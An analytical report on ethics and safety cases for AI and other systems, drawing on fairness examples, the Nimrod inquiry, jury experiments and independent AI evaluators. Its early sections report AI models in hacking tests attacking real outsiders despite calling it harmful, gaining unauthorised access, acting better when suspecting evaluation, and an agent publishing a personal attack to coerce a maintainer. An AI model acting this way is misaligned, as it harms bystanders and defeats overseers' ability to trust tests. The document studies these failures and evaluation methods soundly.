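A model's good answers to moral questions might only repeat arguments from its training data. A better test of moral competence varies the details of each question. The answer should change when a morally important detail changes, such as whether a patient consented, and stay the same when only the patient's name changes. A model that passes can apply moral considerations to new cases, at least when asked to.

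A model that answers moral questions well may not act on its answers. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes tests of what models can do from tests of whether they will misbehave. Asking a model moral questions is a test of what it can do. Inferring good conduct from good answers depends on the warrant that the model does what it judges right, and recent evidence counts against assuming this.

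UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, during tests of models' hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took hostile actions against real people unconnected to the test, though it caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the situation in a simulation with no internet access. They stopped the model just before it acted and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue, and in others they asked it directly about the target and the limits of its task.

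With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12 per cent), though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 31 per cent.

Six of the seven Anthropic and OpenAI models in this comparison frequently carried out attacks that they described, when asked, as harmful to real people. The size of this gap between the models' actions and their answers depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

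Reading the model's reasoning instead of its answers may not give a developer reliable evidence. In the runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered harm to real people only 11 to 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often justified itself by concluding that its target was simulated, but the researchers judged its grounds invalid. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI assistant as a sign that the target was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Someone who checked only whether the model had given a reason, and not whether the reason was valid, could have been wrongly reassured.

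Good conduct in a test is better evidence than good answers, but a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. The newest Anthropic model in the comparison behaved better than earlier ones, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be under evaluation. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Three hundred clean runs with such a model might be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions that it is in one.

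These experiments concern one kind of task, with some of the models' safeguards switched off, so they don't show how often a booking assistant would pressure a passenger into a more expensive ride. But they do mean that an author who offers a model's moral answers as evidence of its conduct needs separate evidence that the two are connected. Bad answers are more informative. If a booking assistant answers that lying to passengers is acceptable, the company has a strong reason not to deploy it. Employers treat job interviews in much the same way, and they also ask for references because people don't always live up to their stated principles.

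### Learning from failures after deployment

Engineers can use accidents to correct a safety case. If a pump gives a patient an overdose, they know that something in the case was wrong and can go back through the tests, the hazard list and the assumptions to find it.

The July incident led to corrections of this kind. UK AISI had not told the models to avoid deceiving people outside the test. Cyber Daily, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the institute's explanation that "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary" for models with alignment training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs and says that the institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

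Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that investigators can search much more widely once they know what to look for. The company had scanned about 141,000 records of its own models' tests and found three cases in which a model gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It later found a fourth case in records the scan had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, found the same four cases and no others as serious, and notified everyone affected. The search was possible because internet access leaves traces, such as web addresses, that software can find.

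Some ethical failures are just as easy to see. Anthropic describes a case in which a volunteer who maintains widely used software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This attempt at coercion clearly falls under PRAISE's autonomy principle, and the victim was almost certain to notice it.

An absence of complaints is poor evidence that a system has wronged no one. A passenger who pays £2 more because of a preselected button probably will not notice, and neither will an applicant whom a biased model ranks slightly too low. Each loss is small, and to see it the person would need to know how the system treats other people or what they would otherwise have chosen. If 300 randomly chosen passengers take a ride and none complains, the rule of three puts the complaint rate below about 1 per cent. But if only one wronged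 passenger in 20 complains, up to 20 per cent of passengers could have been wronged.

Somebody has to look for failures like these. As part of the monitoring that PRAISE requires, the operator could rerun the preselection experiment every few months and compare groups of passengers. Amsterdam discovered through measuring error rates in a live pilot, not through applicants, that its welfare model's bias had reversed. Journalists also measured error rates for COMPAS. But monitoring finds only what somebody has decided to measure, whereas an accident can reveal a hazard that nobody had identified.

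Changing norms can also undermine an ethics case. Suppose that in 2026 the taxi company's ethics case concludes that cameras inside the taxis are acceptable because they deter assaults and the company deletes the recordings after a week. By 2032 many people find it intolerable for a company to film them on the way to a clinic or a place of worship. Every factual statement in the case may still be true, and nothing has happened that would count as an accident.

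Some philosophers would say that the cameras were always wrong and that people have now realised it. Others would say that the cameras were acceptable by the standards of 2026 and no longer are. On either view, the company has to reopen the case, because passengers now have an objection that the case doesn't address. That objection may be wrong. The change might have come from a careful public debate about surveillance, or from a false rumour that staff watch the recordings for fun.

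Safety norms change too, as the proposals to replace "grossly disproportionate" in nuclear regulation show. But a change in safety law usually comes with a date and a new text, so companies know when they have to revise their cases, whereas public attitudes toward cameras change without any announcement.

The system itself can also shift norms in the company's favour. After six years of filmed journeys, passengers may stop objecting simply because they are used to the cameras or have no other way to get home. Porter and colleagues suggest that, in the long run, one sign that PRAISE is effective would be that people welcome systems with ethics cases more gratefully than systems without them. That could happen because the systems had become more acceptable, or only because people had come to expect less.

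An author can prepare for some of this by stating what would reopen the case: a new law or court ruling, a rise in complaints from one group, or the closure of the bus route that gave passengers an alternative to being filmed. A fixed review date would help with changes nobody foresaw, especially if the reviewers also spoke to people who had stopped using the taxis.

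## Explicitness: what is gained and lost by writing the reasons down

If a taxi company lists in advance what would make it reopen its ethics case, critics can hold it to that list. Proponents expect a similar benefit from writing down every claim and assumption, and this benefit is easiest to see in a single step of an argument.

### One warrant, written down

Burr and Leslie give the example of a hospital model that picks out patients likely to get worse. Concluding that the model is fair because it passed a fairness test depends on the warrant that the fairness constraint suits this hospital, which a team can easily leave unstated.

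In one version of the example, the team adjusts the model until its output is uncorrelated with a protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. Suppose the hospital receives 1,000 patients from each of two ethnic groups, and the first group is sicker. If the model flags 150 patients in each group, the test result is still perfect, because the rate is 15 per cent for both.

| | First group | Second group |
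|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 150 | 150 |
| Will get worse | 200 | 100 |
| Missed, at the very least | 50 | 0 |
| Flagged needlessly, at the very least | 0 | 50 |

The constraint forces the model to miss 50 people in the first group and raise 50 false alarms in the second, no matter how well it can tell patients apart.

If the case contains only the claim and the test result, a critic who checks the test will find nothing wrong. If the team also states that equal flag rates are the right measure for this hospital, a doctor who knows that one group is sicker can challenge that assumption. The team can then change the measure or defend it, perhaps by arguing that the other group only looks healthier because doctors have diagnosed its illnesses less often.

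Writing down a warrant in a safety case turns an assumption that its authors may not have noticed into a statement that others can dispute. Once engineers have stated that an insulin pump works the same way on a patient as on the bench, a nurse can point out that patients sleep on the tubing. Written warrants are useful in ethics cases for the same reason, and authors and critics don't need to share any values to benefit from them. Ethics cases may benefit more, because a definition of fairness that seems obvious to a data scientist can seem perverse to a patient.

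A test can settle the nurse's objection but perhaps not the doctor's. Even so, the hospital is better off knowing about the disagreement before it uses the model.

Burr and Leslie's own warrant is that a representative group chose the constraint after discussion. From this the doctor learns who made the choice, but not whether they knew that one patient group was sicker or what they thought justified missing 50 patients. An author can state the facts, the value choices or who made those choices, and still leave out the rest.

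### Agreements that lack a shared reason

The members of the hospital's group all support equal flag rates, but they may not have the same reason. One might want each community to get an equal share of the nurses' attention, another might distrust the diagnosis records, and a third might want to avoid a lawsuit. If the hospital asks them for a joint justification, they may discover that they disagree about the reasons and end up with no constraint.

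The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that legal systems often work by avoiding such discoveries. People agree on an outcome and a narrow explanation for it, and leave out their deeper principles. In the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), Sunstein gives the example of protecting endangered species. People can support the same law because they think we have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Sunstein also quotes Stephen Breyer, who said that the US Sentencing Commission relied on past practice instead of ranking crimes on principle because there were "such good arguments all over the place pointing in opposite directions".

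Sunstein thinks this reticence has moral as well as practical value. Judges have many cases and little time, and they have to keep working together. They show each other respect by not attacking one another's deepest commitments when a case doesn't require it.

If Sunstein is right, a method that demands reasons could destroy agreements that were doing some good. But in Sunstein's account, people in these agreements almost always do give reasons, and they try to keep them at the lowest level of abstraction that will decide the case. "We use equal flag rates because the diagnosis records are unreliable" is a low-level reason, and a critic can still challenge it.

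Safety cases already work this way. Sunstein notes that American legislators have created regulators by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or leave a "margin of safety", without agreeing on what those terms require. Similarly, an engineer can cite "reasonably practicable", and the case law on it, without holding any theory of what a life is worth.

The objection applies more strongly to PRAISE because Porter and colleagues build a contractualist standard into its top-level claim. A utilitarian on the council might support every practical arrangement for the robo-taxis and still be unable to endorse that claim. An author could avoid this problem by defending the arrangements on practical grounds and letting readers supply their own ethical theory, but the claim would then be less ambitious.

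Some agreements ought to break down when people have to spell out what they mean. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguishes agreements on particular practices from agreements on abstract formulas, such as equality under the law. AI ethics has plenty of abstract agreements. Porter and colleagues report that public and private bodies published well over 80 major sets of principles for AI between 2014 and 2019, with a consensus around values such as justice, transparency and privacy. People can easily agree on justice when nobody has to say what it requires of a triage model. But the hospital has to use some fairness constraint, and if the ethics case doesn't define "fair", the data scientist will choose one without telling anybody.

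Sunstein designed the theory mainly for people who take part in the law, and judges on the same court are roughly equals. A company has much more power over the pedestrians its taxis put at risk. It would be odd to call it respect when the company withholds its reasons from them, because doing so protects the company from an argument.

If the case leaves out the deeper reasons, later reviewers also can't tell when one has stopped applying. For example, if the hospital's diagnosis records improve, the member who distrusted them no longer has a reason to support equal flag rates, while the member who wanted an equal share of attention still does. The author could instead list each member's reasons without asking the others to endorse them. Some agreements would break down even then, especially if a member would be ashamed to see their real reason in print.

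### Mock jurors and the price of a life

Writing reasons down can also harm whoever writes them. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after six people suffered severe burns in a Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car. They had a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, valued each death in a fuel fire at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all such fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. One juror told reporters that people seemed to be "just like numbers" to GM.

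The economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that Ivey's mistake was to set the value of preventing a death too low. Estimates available around the time of the trial put it at about $7 million, 35 times Ivey's figure. That raises the benefit to $77 per car and makes moving the tank an easy decision. Viscusi could correct the figure only because Ivey had written it down.

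For *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi tested by experiment whether jurors would be more lenient towards a company that did the analysis properly. He recruited 489 people eligible for jury service and gave different groups different versions of a story about a car company. In the main versions, the company had chosen not to redesign an electrical system, though the change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

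The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up experiment with 206 people.

| What the company had done | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and lives | 85% | $1 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| An analysis valuing each life at $3 million, the US road safety regulator's figure at the time | No fewer | $10 million |
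| An analysis by a staff engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| An analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had made the company's cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

In the first experiment, participants punished companies much more heavily, though no more often, for weighing lives against costs. They punished the company that followed the regulator's practice most heavily. Viscusi suggests that its $3 million figure acted as an anchor, which participants felt they had to exceed to send the company a message.

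The psychologist Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that the results might partly reflect a clash of values. The outcome was the same in every version, but the basis for the company's decision varied. Participants may have thought it worse to accept ten deaths knowingly than to assume that the risk was small. That moral view is defensible and could explain why any analysis at all raised the award, but not why the award nearly tripled when the company placed a higher value on life. Viscusi's anchoring explanation fits that increase better.

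MacCoun also points out that such experiments can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. The participants decided alone, but real jurors talk to each other. Groups are somewhat less prone than individuals to at least one related bias, overestimating in hindsight how predictable an accident was.

Viscusi (2002) found that the award depended on how the company presented its analysis. When the company explained its analysis, the median award fell back to the level it would have paid with no analysis. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a full argument instead of a bare calculation. However, participants who read the explanation also learned that the company had made other design changes that might save more lives for less money, so they may have been rewarding its conduct rather than responding to the explanation itself.

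The danger also depends on who reads the document. Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges were less inclined than jurors to expect zero risk, although MacCoun doubts that judges are much better at resisting hindsight. In Britain, juries seldom hear injury claims and courts rarely award punitive damages, so an honest document is less dangerous to a British taxi company than to an American one.

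An honest ethics case for design B would state that the company expects five pedestrians to die each year where three die now, and a newspaper could still print that sentence on its own. Companies that fear this may choose not to do the analysis. GM later told its staff to avoid the word "defect", and its officials held safety meetings at which everyone nodded in favour of action that nobody intended to take. In 2014 GM recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch that had killed people, and Viscusi found no sign that it had ever weighed the risk systematically. He thinks earlier verdicts probably taught GM to keep quiet. This is plausible, but large companies have many other reasons for not discussing their mistakes.

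Viscusi proposes a legal "safe harbour" for companies that follow the government's procedure and use the government's value for a life. If such a company's analysis shows that a safety measure costs more than it is worth, injured people could not cite the analysis in court unless the company cited it first. This would be hard to copy for ethics, because no government has published a procedure for weighing privacy against convenience, and keeping an ethics case from the people it concerns would defeat much of its purpose. But Viscusi's experiments are about safety decisions, so they count at least as much against explicit safety cases as against explicit ethics cases.

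### Burying readers in detail

A company can hide a fact by publishing it among more material than anyone has time to read. Burr and Leslie mention the tactic of handing over large amounts of evidence just before a legal case, when the other side has no time to go through it. They also worry that software will automatically produce so much documentation that developers stop thinking about what it contains and the people affected have to work out which parts matter.

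Suppose the hospital's ethics case refers to 4,000 pages of reports, and the 50 missed patients appear on one of those pages. The hospital has disclosed the problem, but a reader who spends two minutes on each page needs about 133 hours to be sure of finding it.

A well-organised case should be easier to check than a collection of reports, because each document has to support a particular claim. Someone who doubts that the model is fair can go straight to the evidence for fairness. However, the author still chooses which evidence to include and has little reason to draw attention to the worst result.

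Burr and Leslie borrow an idea from the law of evidence that could help, which is that a fact is material if it could affect the outcome of a case. The hospital could leave out evidence on points that nobody disputes, but it would have to report the missed patients near the top, because they could overturn the fairness claim. Burr and Leslie also adopt the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that trust depends on being able to "actively check one another's claims". By that standard, a one-page list of errors and a staff member who answers questions about it may be more useful than the 4,000 pages.

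### Exact diagrams, vague words

A GSN diagram can make a vague claim look as precise as a testable one. It uses the same rectangle for "the pump cannot exceed the prescribed dose in any hour" and "the service respects passengers' dignity", and the same arrows to link each to its evidence. An engineer can say exactly which measurement would refute the claim about the pump, but hardly any finding would refute the claim about dignity.

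Even after improving the claim that their tool is fair, Burr and Leslie claim only that using it "can help advance" health equity. This would be true if the tool helped one neglected patient once, however carefully the team defined health equity. A claim that the tool misses no larger share of deteriorating patients in poor districts than in rich ones would be much easier to refute, and therefore more informative.

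Readers can protect themselves by replacing each vague word with its definition. For example, "the model is fair" becomes "the model flags 15 per cent of each group", which is exact and true but sounds much less reassuring. The vagueness is in the step from that measurement to the word "fair".

If no regulator or court has precisely defined a vague word, whoever writes an ethics case has to define it or admit that it has no definite meaning. A box that reads "no accepted threshold; the panel judged this tolerable" makes the diagram look less finished, but it stops readers from mistaking a judgement for a measurement.

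### Arguments written after the decision

A company might decide to launch its taxis and only then hire someone to write the ethics case. Burr and Leslie acknowledge that their method could encourage after-the-fact arguments, because a team may be able to write out its full reasoning only once it has its claims and evidence. They reply that this late stage is also when the team can see whether the evidence is sufficient and may discover a faulty assumption.

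An argument written in June can be sound, because the missed patients are an equally good reason to reject a constraint no matter when somebody mentions them. But a late argument may misrepresent why the company acted, which matters if readers want to predict how it will act next time.

There is also a statistical problem. Suppose an unfair model has a 20 per cent chance of passing any one test of fairness by luck, and the team tries five unrelated tests. The chance that it passes at least one is

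1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent.

Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would usually be lower. But the team can still search its results for a measure the model passes and write a sincere-sounding warrant for it. A critic who sees only the finished case cannot tell whether the team chose the measure this way or on principle before testing. Safety engineers have less room to do this when a regulator has already set the limit they must meet.

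Dating each version of the case would help. Burr and Leslie recommend building a case in phases, starting with an outline of the main claims and the evidence the team expects to find. If the hospital publishes its outline before testing the model, anyone can compare its fairness measure with the one in the final case. Changing the measure may be legitimate, but the hospital then has to explain the change.

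Burr and Leslie go further, arguing that having to connect actions with justifications throughout a project prevents "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to make a questionable project look respectable. This is too optimistic, because a company can also write those connections afterwards. An outline published before the company knew the results is much harder to fake.

### Facts, value choices and the people who made them

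Stating facts explicitly works the same way in ethics assurance as in safety assurance. A hospital can publish its model's flag rates as easily as a manufacturer can publish a pump's failure rate. Either can also make the figures hard to find by putting them in an appendix, and in either case the written figures could be used against the organization in a jury trial.

The practice of stating value choices explicitly carries over from safety cases to ethics cases, with changes. A safety case can usually just name the legal test. An ethics case has to state the choice, a practical reason for it and its drawbacks, for example: "We chose equal flag rates because we distrust the diagnosis records, and if the records are right we will miss at least 50 patients in the first group." This statement doesn't need a moral theory, but it does need a date and a record of anyone who agreed to the choice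 for other reasons.

An ethics case also needs to be more explicit about who made the choices behind it. Well-known public institutions made most of the choices behind a British safety case, but those behind an ethics case may have been made by a dozen people. Readers need to know whom these people represented, who paid them and who disagreed.

The trial of PRAISE on Dora, the system that telephones patients, shows how much this information can matter. Kaas and colleagues applied the argument themselves in four workshops, and three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer. Their summary table leaves the cells for inequalities affecting the developer and healthcare providers blank, which they explain means only that the workshop identified none. Since the developer's staff took part, its blank cell is fairly good evidence that there were none to find. The blank for healthcare providers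 is weaker evidence, because no author lists a hospital affiliation.

Publishing names also has a drawback, because a patient who votes against the model the hospital prefers may need treatment there next month. The hospital could instead publish each participant's role, interests and vote, and let an outside reviewer check the names in private.

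## Scrutiny and debate: who challenges the case and with what power

An outside reviewer can check the names behind a hospital's ethics case, or any other claim in it, but patients gain little if the hospital can ignore the findings. Even an explicit argument goes untested unless someone has the skill to test it, the right to see the evidence and enough power to make the author respond. Industries that rely on safety cases have set up institutions to provide such people.

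### The people around a safety case

The operator of an offshore platform has a legal duty to control the platform's risks, and HSE can prosecute if it fails to. When the operator prepares or revises its safety case, it must consult safety representatives elected by the workers. HSE then decides whether to accept the case. If people die anyway, a public inquiry can demand documents, question witnesses and examine the whole argument in detail.

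Regulators can get a design changed when they have the power to refuse it. In 2009 nuclear regulators from Britain, France and Finland jointly objected to the EPR, a French reactor design. They said its everyday control systems were too closely connected to the systems that protect it in an emergency. The designers separated them further, and the British version gained a backup that doesn't use computers. British regulators approved the design only at the end of 2012.

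*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage review that the GSN standard recommends. Reviewers identify the argument, check that the diagram follows the rules, check that the author has given enough detail to assess it, and then try to defeat the argument. For the insulin pump, they would find the claim, follow the arrows, ask what "adequately safe" means, and then ask what happens if the battery overheats.

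Many reviewers run out of energy before the last stage of a review. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Yu and colleagues report that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may criticise its presentation instead of its reasoning. Safety-case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

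### How the Nimrod safety case failed

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe that could reach 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no fire suppression system.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for it with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

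According to the inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Haddon-Cave, by then a judge, returned to the subject in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. Nobody had properly dealt with some of the hazards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. None of the aircrew or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation. According to *The Nimrod Review*, QinetiQ supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

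On paper, the Nimrod's safety case had an owner, an author and an independent adviser, as an offshore platform's does. Unlike a platform, the Nimrod had no outside regulator that could refuse the case. The Ministry of Defence created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 on Haddon-Cave's recommendation, but the authority is also part of the ministry.

The railways had similar failings. Haddon-Cave cites evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, which killed 31 people. A former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Another witness called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective".

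Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wants them to be short and easy to understand, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He would rename them "risk cases", so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe. He is also wary of GSN, having seen diagrams several yards long that gave their makers a false sense of comfort.

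Burr and Leslie discuss the Nimrod because it is an obvious objection to their method. They blame BAE's culture as well as the document, and conclude that an assurance case helps only an organisation that is already willing to reflect. This is plausible, but it makes the method hard to criticise, because no accident could count against safety cases if defenders credit them whenever a system is safe and blame the culture whenever it isn't.

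They also report two reasons why nobody has measured the benefit well: major accidents are rare, and industries write safety cases in very different ways. Ethics cases might be easier to evaluate in one respect, because many ethical failures are common. If some taxi operators wrote ethics cases and others didn't, researchers could compare within a few months how strongly the two groups' apps nudged passengers.

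### Arguing for safety and looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She wants engineers to spend their time looking for dangers instead. An engineer who has to show that a Nimrod aircraft is safe will collect maintenance records and count successful flights. If asked to find out how it could catch fire, the same engineer will look for fuel lines near hot pipes.

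One reply is that a safety case can include that search, as the insulin pump case does when it goes through the hazards. But the Nimrod case also listed the hazard that proved fatal, and nobody dealt with it.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a better reply in 2020, a revised method called Assurance 2.0. Authors must look for doubts about the case, called defeaters, and write them into it. They must then show that each doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or record it as a residual doubt and explain why it is small enough to accept.

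Yu and colleagues call the two kinds of defeater rebutting and undercutting. Both can be raised against the claim that fuel will not ignite in a certain part of the Nimrod, for which the evidence is 30 years of flying. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. In this case, fuel leaked repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and the pipe is hot enough to light it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Here, the aircraft is now older and flies more, so its past record is a poor guide.

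Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to judge evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. A simple measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

P(evidence | claim is true) ÷ P(evidence | claim is false)

Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 is worthless because it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. This makes Leveson's complaint about confirmation bias more precise. People with this bias collect evidence that fits their claim without asking whether it would also fit the opposite claim.

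An independent reviewer's approval is itself a piece of evidence. In this invented example, half of all cases are sound before anyone reviews them.

| Reviewer | Approves a sound case | Approves an unsound case | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an approved case is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks hard for defeaters | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| Checks only that the authors followed the procedure | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |

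Approval by the reviewer who checks only the procedure changes the probability by about one percentage point. QinetiQ approved a case it hadn't read, so its approval can't have changed the probability by much more.

The same calculation applies to ethics. If the panel that discusses the robo-taxis would approve almost any scheme, its unanimous approval gives the public almost no information. A record of schemes that the panel rejected or changed would be much more informative.

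Searching for defeaters is therefore useful in ethics cases too, and may matter even more there, because people rarely doubt their own good intentions. But people who write defeaters for their own case can choose ones they know how to answer. A taxi company might refute the objection that people dislike new technology and leave out the objection that design B kills two more pedestrians a year.

### Who can refuse an ethics case?

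A company is more likely to face the objections it left out of its case if outsiders can raise them and someone has the power to reject the case. The institutions that scrutinize safety cases have partial equivalents for ethics cases.

| Role | Safety case for an offshore platform | Ethics case for robo-taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for the claim | The operator, which has a legal duty to control the risks | The company, but only for specific wrongs such as discrimination or misuse of personal data |
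| Reviewing the argument | HSE's specialists | Ethicists or auditors, whom the company often chooses and pays |
| Refusing permission | HSE | The local licensing authority, within the limits of its powers |
| Investigating failures | HSE or a public inquiry | Courts, regulators or journalists, depending on the harm |

Under the permit scheme in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local authority that licenses taxis. That authority could ask to see an ethics case before deciding, though the Act doesn't require one. The Information Commissioner's Office can order a company to stop using people's data unlawfully. Neither body has a general power to refuse a service because somebody could reasonably object to it.

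Research ethics committees in medicine show that a body with such a power can work. Researchers can't begin a clinical trial of a medicine in the UK without a favourable opinion from one of these committees, which include lay members as well as experts. The committee can insist on changes to the consent form or turn the trial down. But it has an easier job than anyone assessing robo-taxis, because a trial has a fixed plan and its participants can read about the risks and decline, whereas pedestrians can't decline to share a street with the taxis.

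A similar committee could have authority over some uses of AI, but it's less clear that it should judge every claim that a system is ethically acceptable. A safety regulator that refuses a platform can point to a risk that the operator hasn't reduced, whereas a committee that refused a lawful taxi service on contested moral grounds would be exercising considerable power over people who disagree with it. Refusing a case because it leaves out an affected group or an important objection would be easier to justify.

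### Active enquiry and ethics washing

Burr and Leslie rely more on conversation than on refusal. Their approach, which they call "active enquiry", is based on O'Neill's idea of checking one another's claims. A project team shouldn't present its case to the public as a finished fact. Anyone affected can question the evidence, the reasoning or the goal, and the team revises the case in response. A patient might say that the hospital's tests are too small, or that it cares too much about equal flag rates and too little about sick people who go unflagged.

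Burr and Leslie propose deliberative dialogue as one way to do this, in which people weigh information from several points of view and try to reach a considered judgement together, without assuming at the start that they agree. They expect participants to trust the resulting system more, because they will recognise their own values in the case or at least understand the trade-offs. That trust would be welcome if the discussion had improved the system, but the company wouldn't have earned it if only the participants' feelings had changed.

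The Nimrod Review suggests a reason other than legitimacy to involve affected people. Haddon-Cave quotes an air force commander who said that air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft fly and have the greatest personal interest in their safety. A wheelchair user likewise knows which kerbs a taxi can't serve and has a strong reason to report them.

Critics worry that companies will use ethics cases for ethics washing. Burr and Leslie think it is too easy to reply that people can misuse any tool. They argue that an explicit case exposes weak arguments to criticism, so critics can demand improvements or use the law to hold the organisation to account.

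This answer works only if critics can see the case and have time to read it. Burr and Leslie admit that intellectual property rights and a lack of technical knowledge keep many people from examining a case. They suggest giving sensitive evidence to independent auditors and publishing the case in layers, with a plain version for the public. A company that publishes only the plain version could still use it for ethics washing, since readers would have to take the evidence on trust.

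Money also affects who can challenge the case, because the company pays its staff to write it, while a residents' group has to criticise it in its members' spare time. Canada's federal government funds members of the public and Indigenous groups to take part in assessments of large projects such as mines. A council could charge the taxi company a fee and use it to hire an expert whom the residents choose.

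### What AI companies let outsiders see

Outsiders have begun to criticise safety cases for advanced AI models. Feakins and colleagues found significant limitations in this work, even where AI researchers had drawn explicitly on the experience of safety engineers. They used published "sketches" of safety cases to build a case study about a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

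All three authors work at the University of York, which promotes its own methods for AI safety cases, so they are not neutral. But other researchers can compare the criticism with the sketches, because both are public. Proponents of assurance cases hope for this kind of open debate, although an academic paper can't oblige a developer to change anything.

The companies have recently given some critics more access, though on differing terms. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

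| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Selected models, data and monitoring systems, with restrictions on conversations with staff |
| Company's control over publication | Cannot veto reports, but can require some redactions | May request the removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
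| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether their findings depended on it | How redactions, or a refusal to confirm what staff said, affect their conclusions |

The Anthropic terms come from two reports, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and from METR's account of an assessment it published in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's team and Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the detailed conditions.

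Apollo's task resembles a review of four sub-claims in a safety case. It will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Unlike many claims in ethics cases, these are specific enough for Apollo to find one of them false.

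Critics told NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that OpenAI's programme falls far short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can talk in any depth. Von Arx said conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

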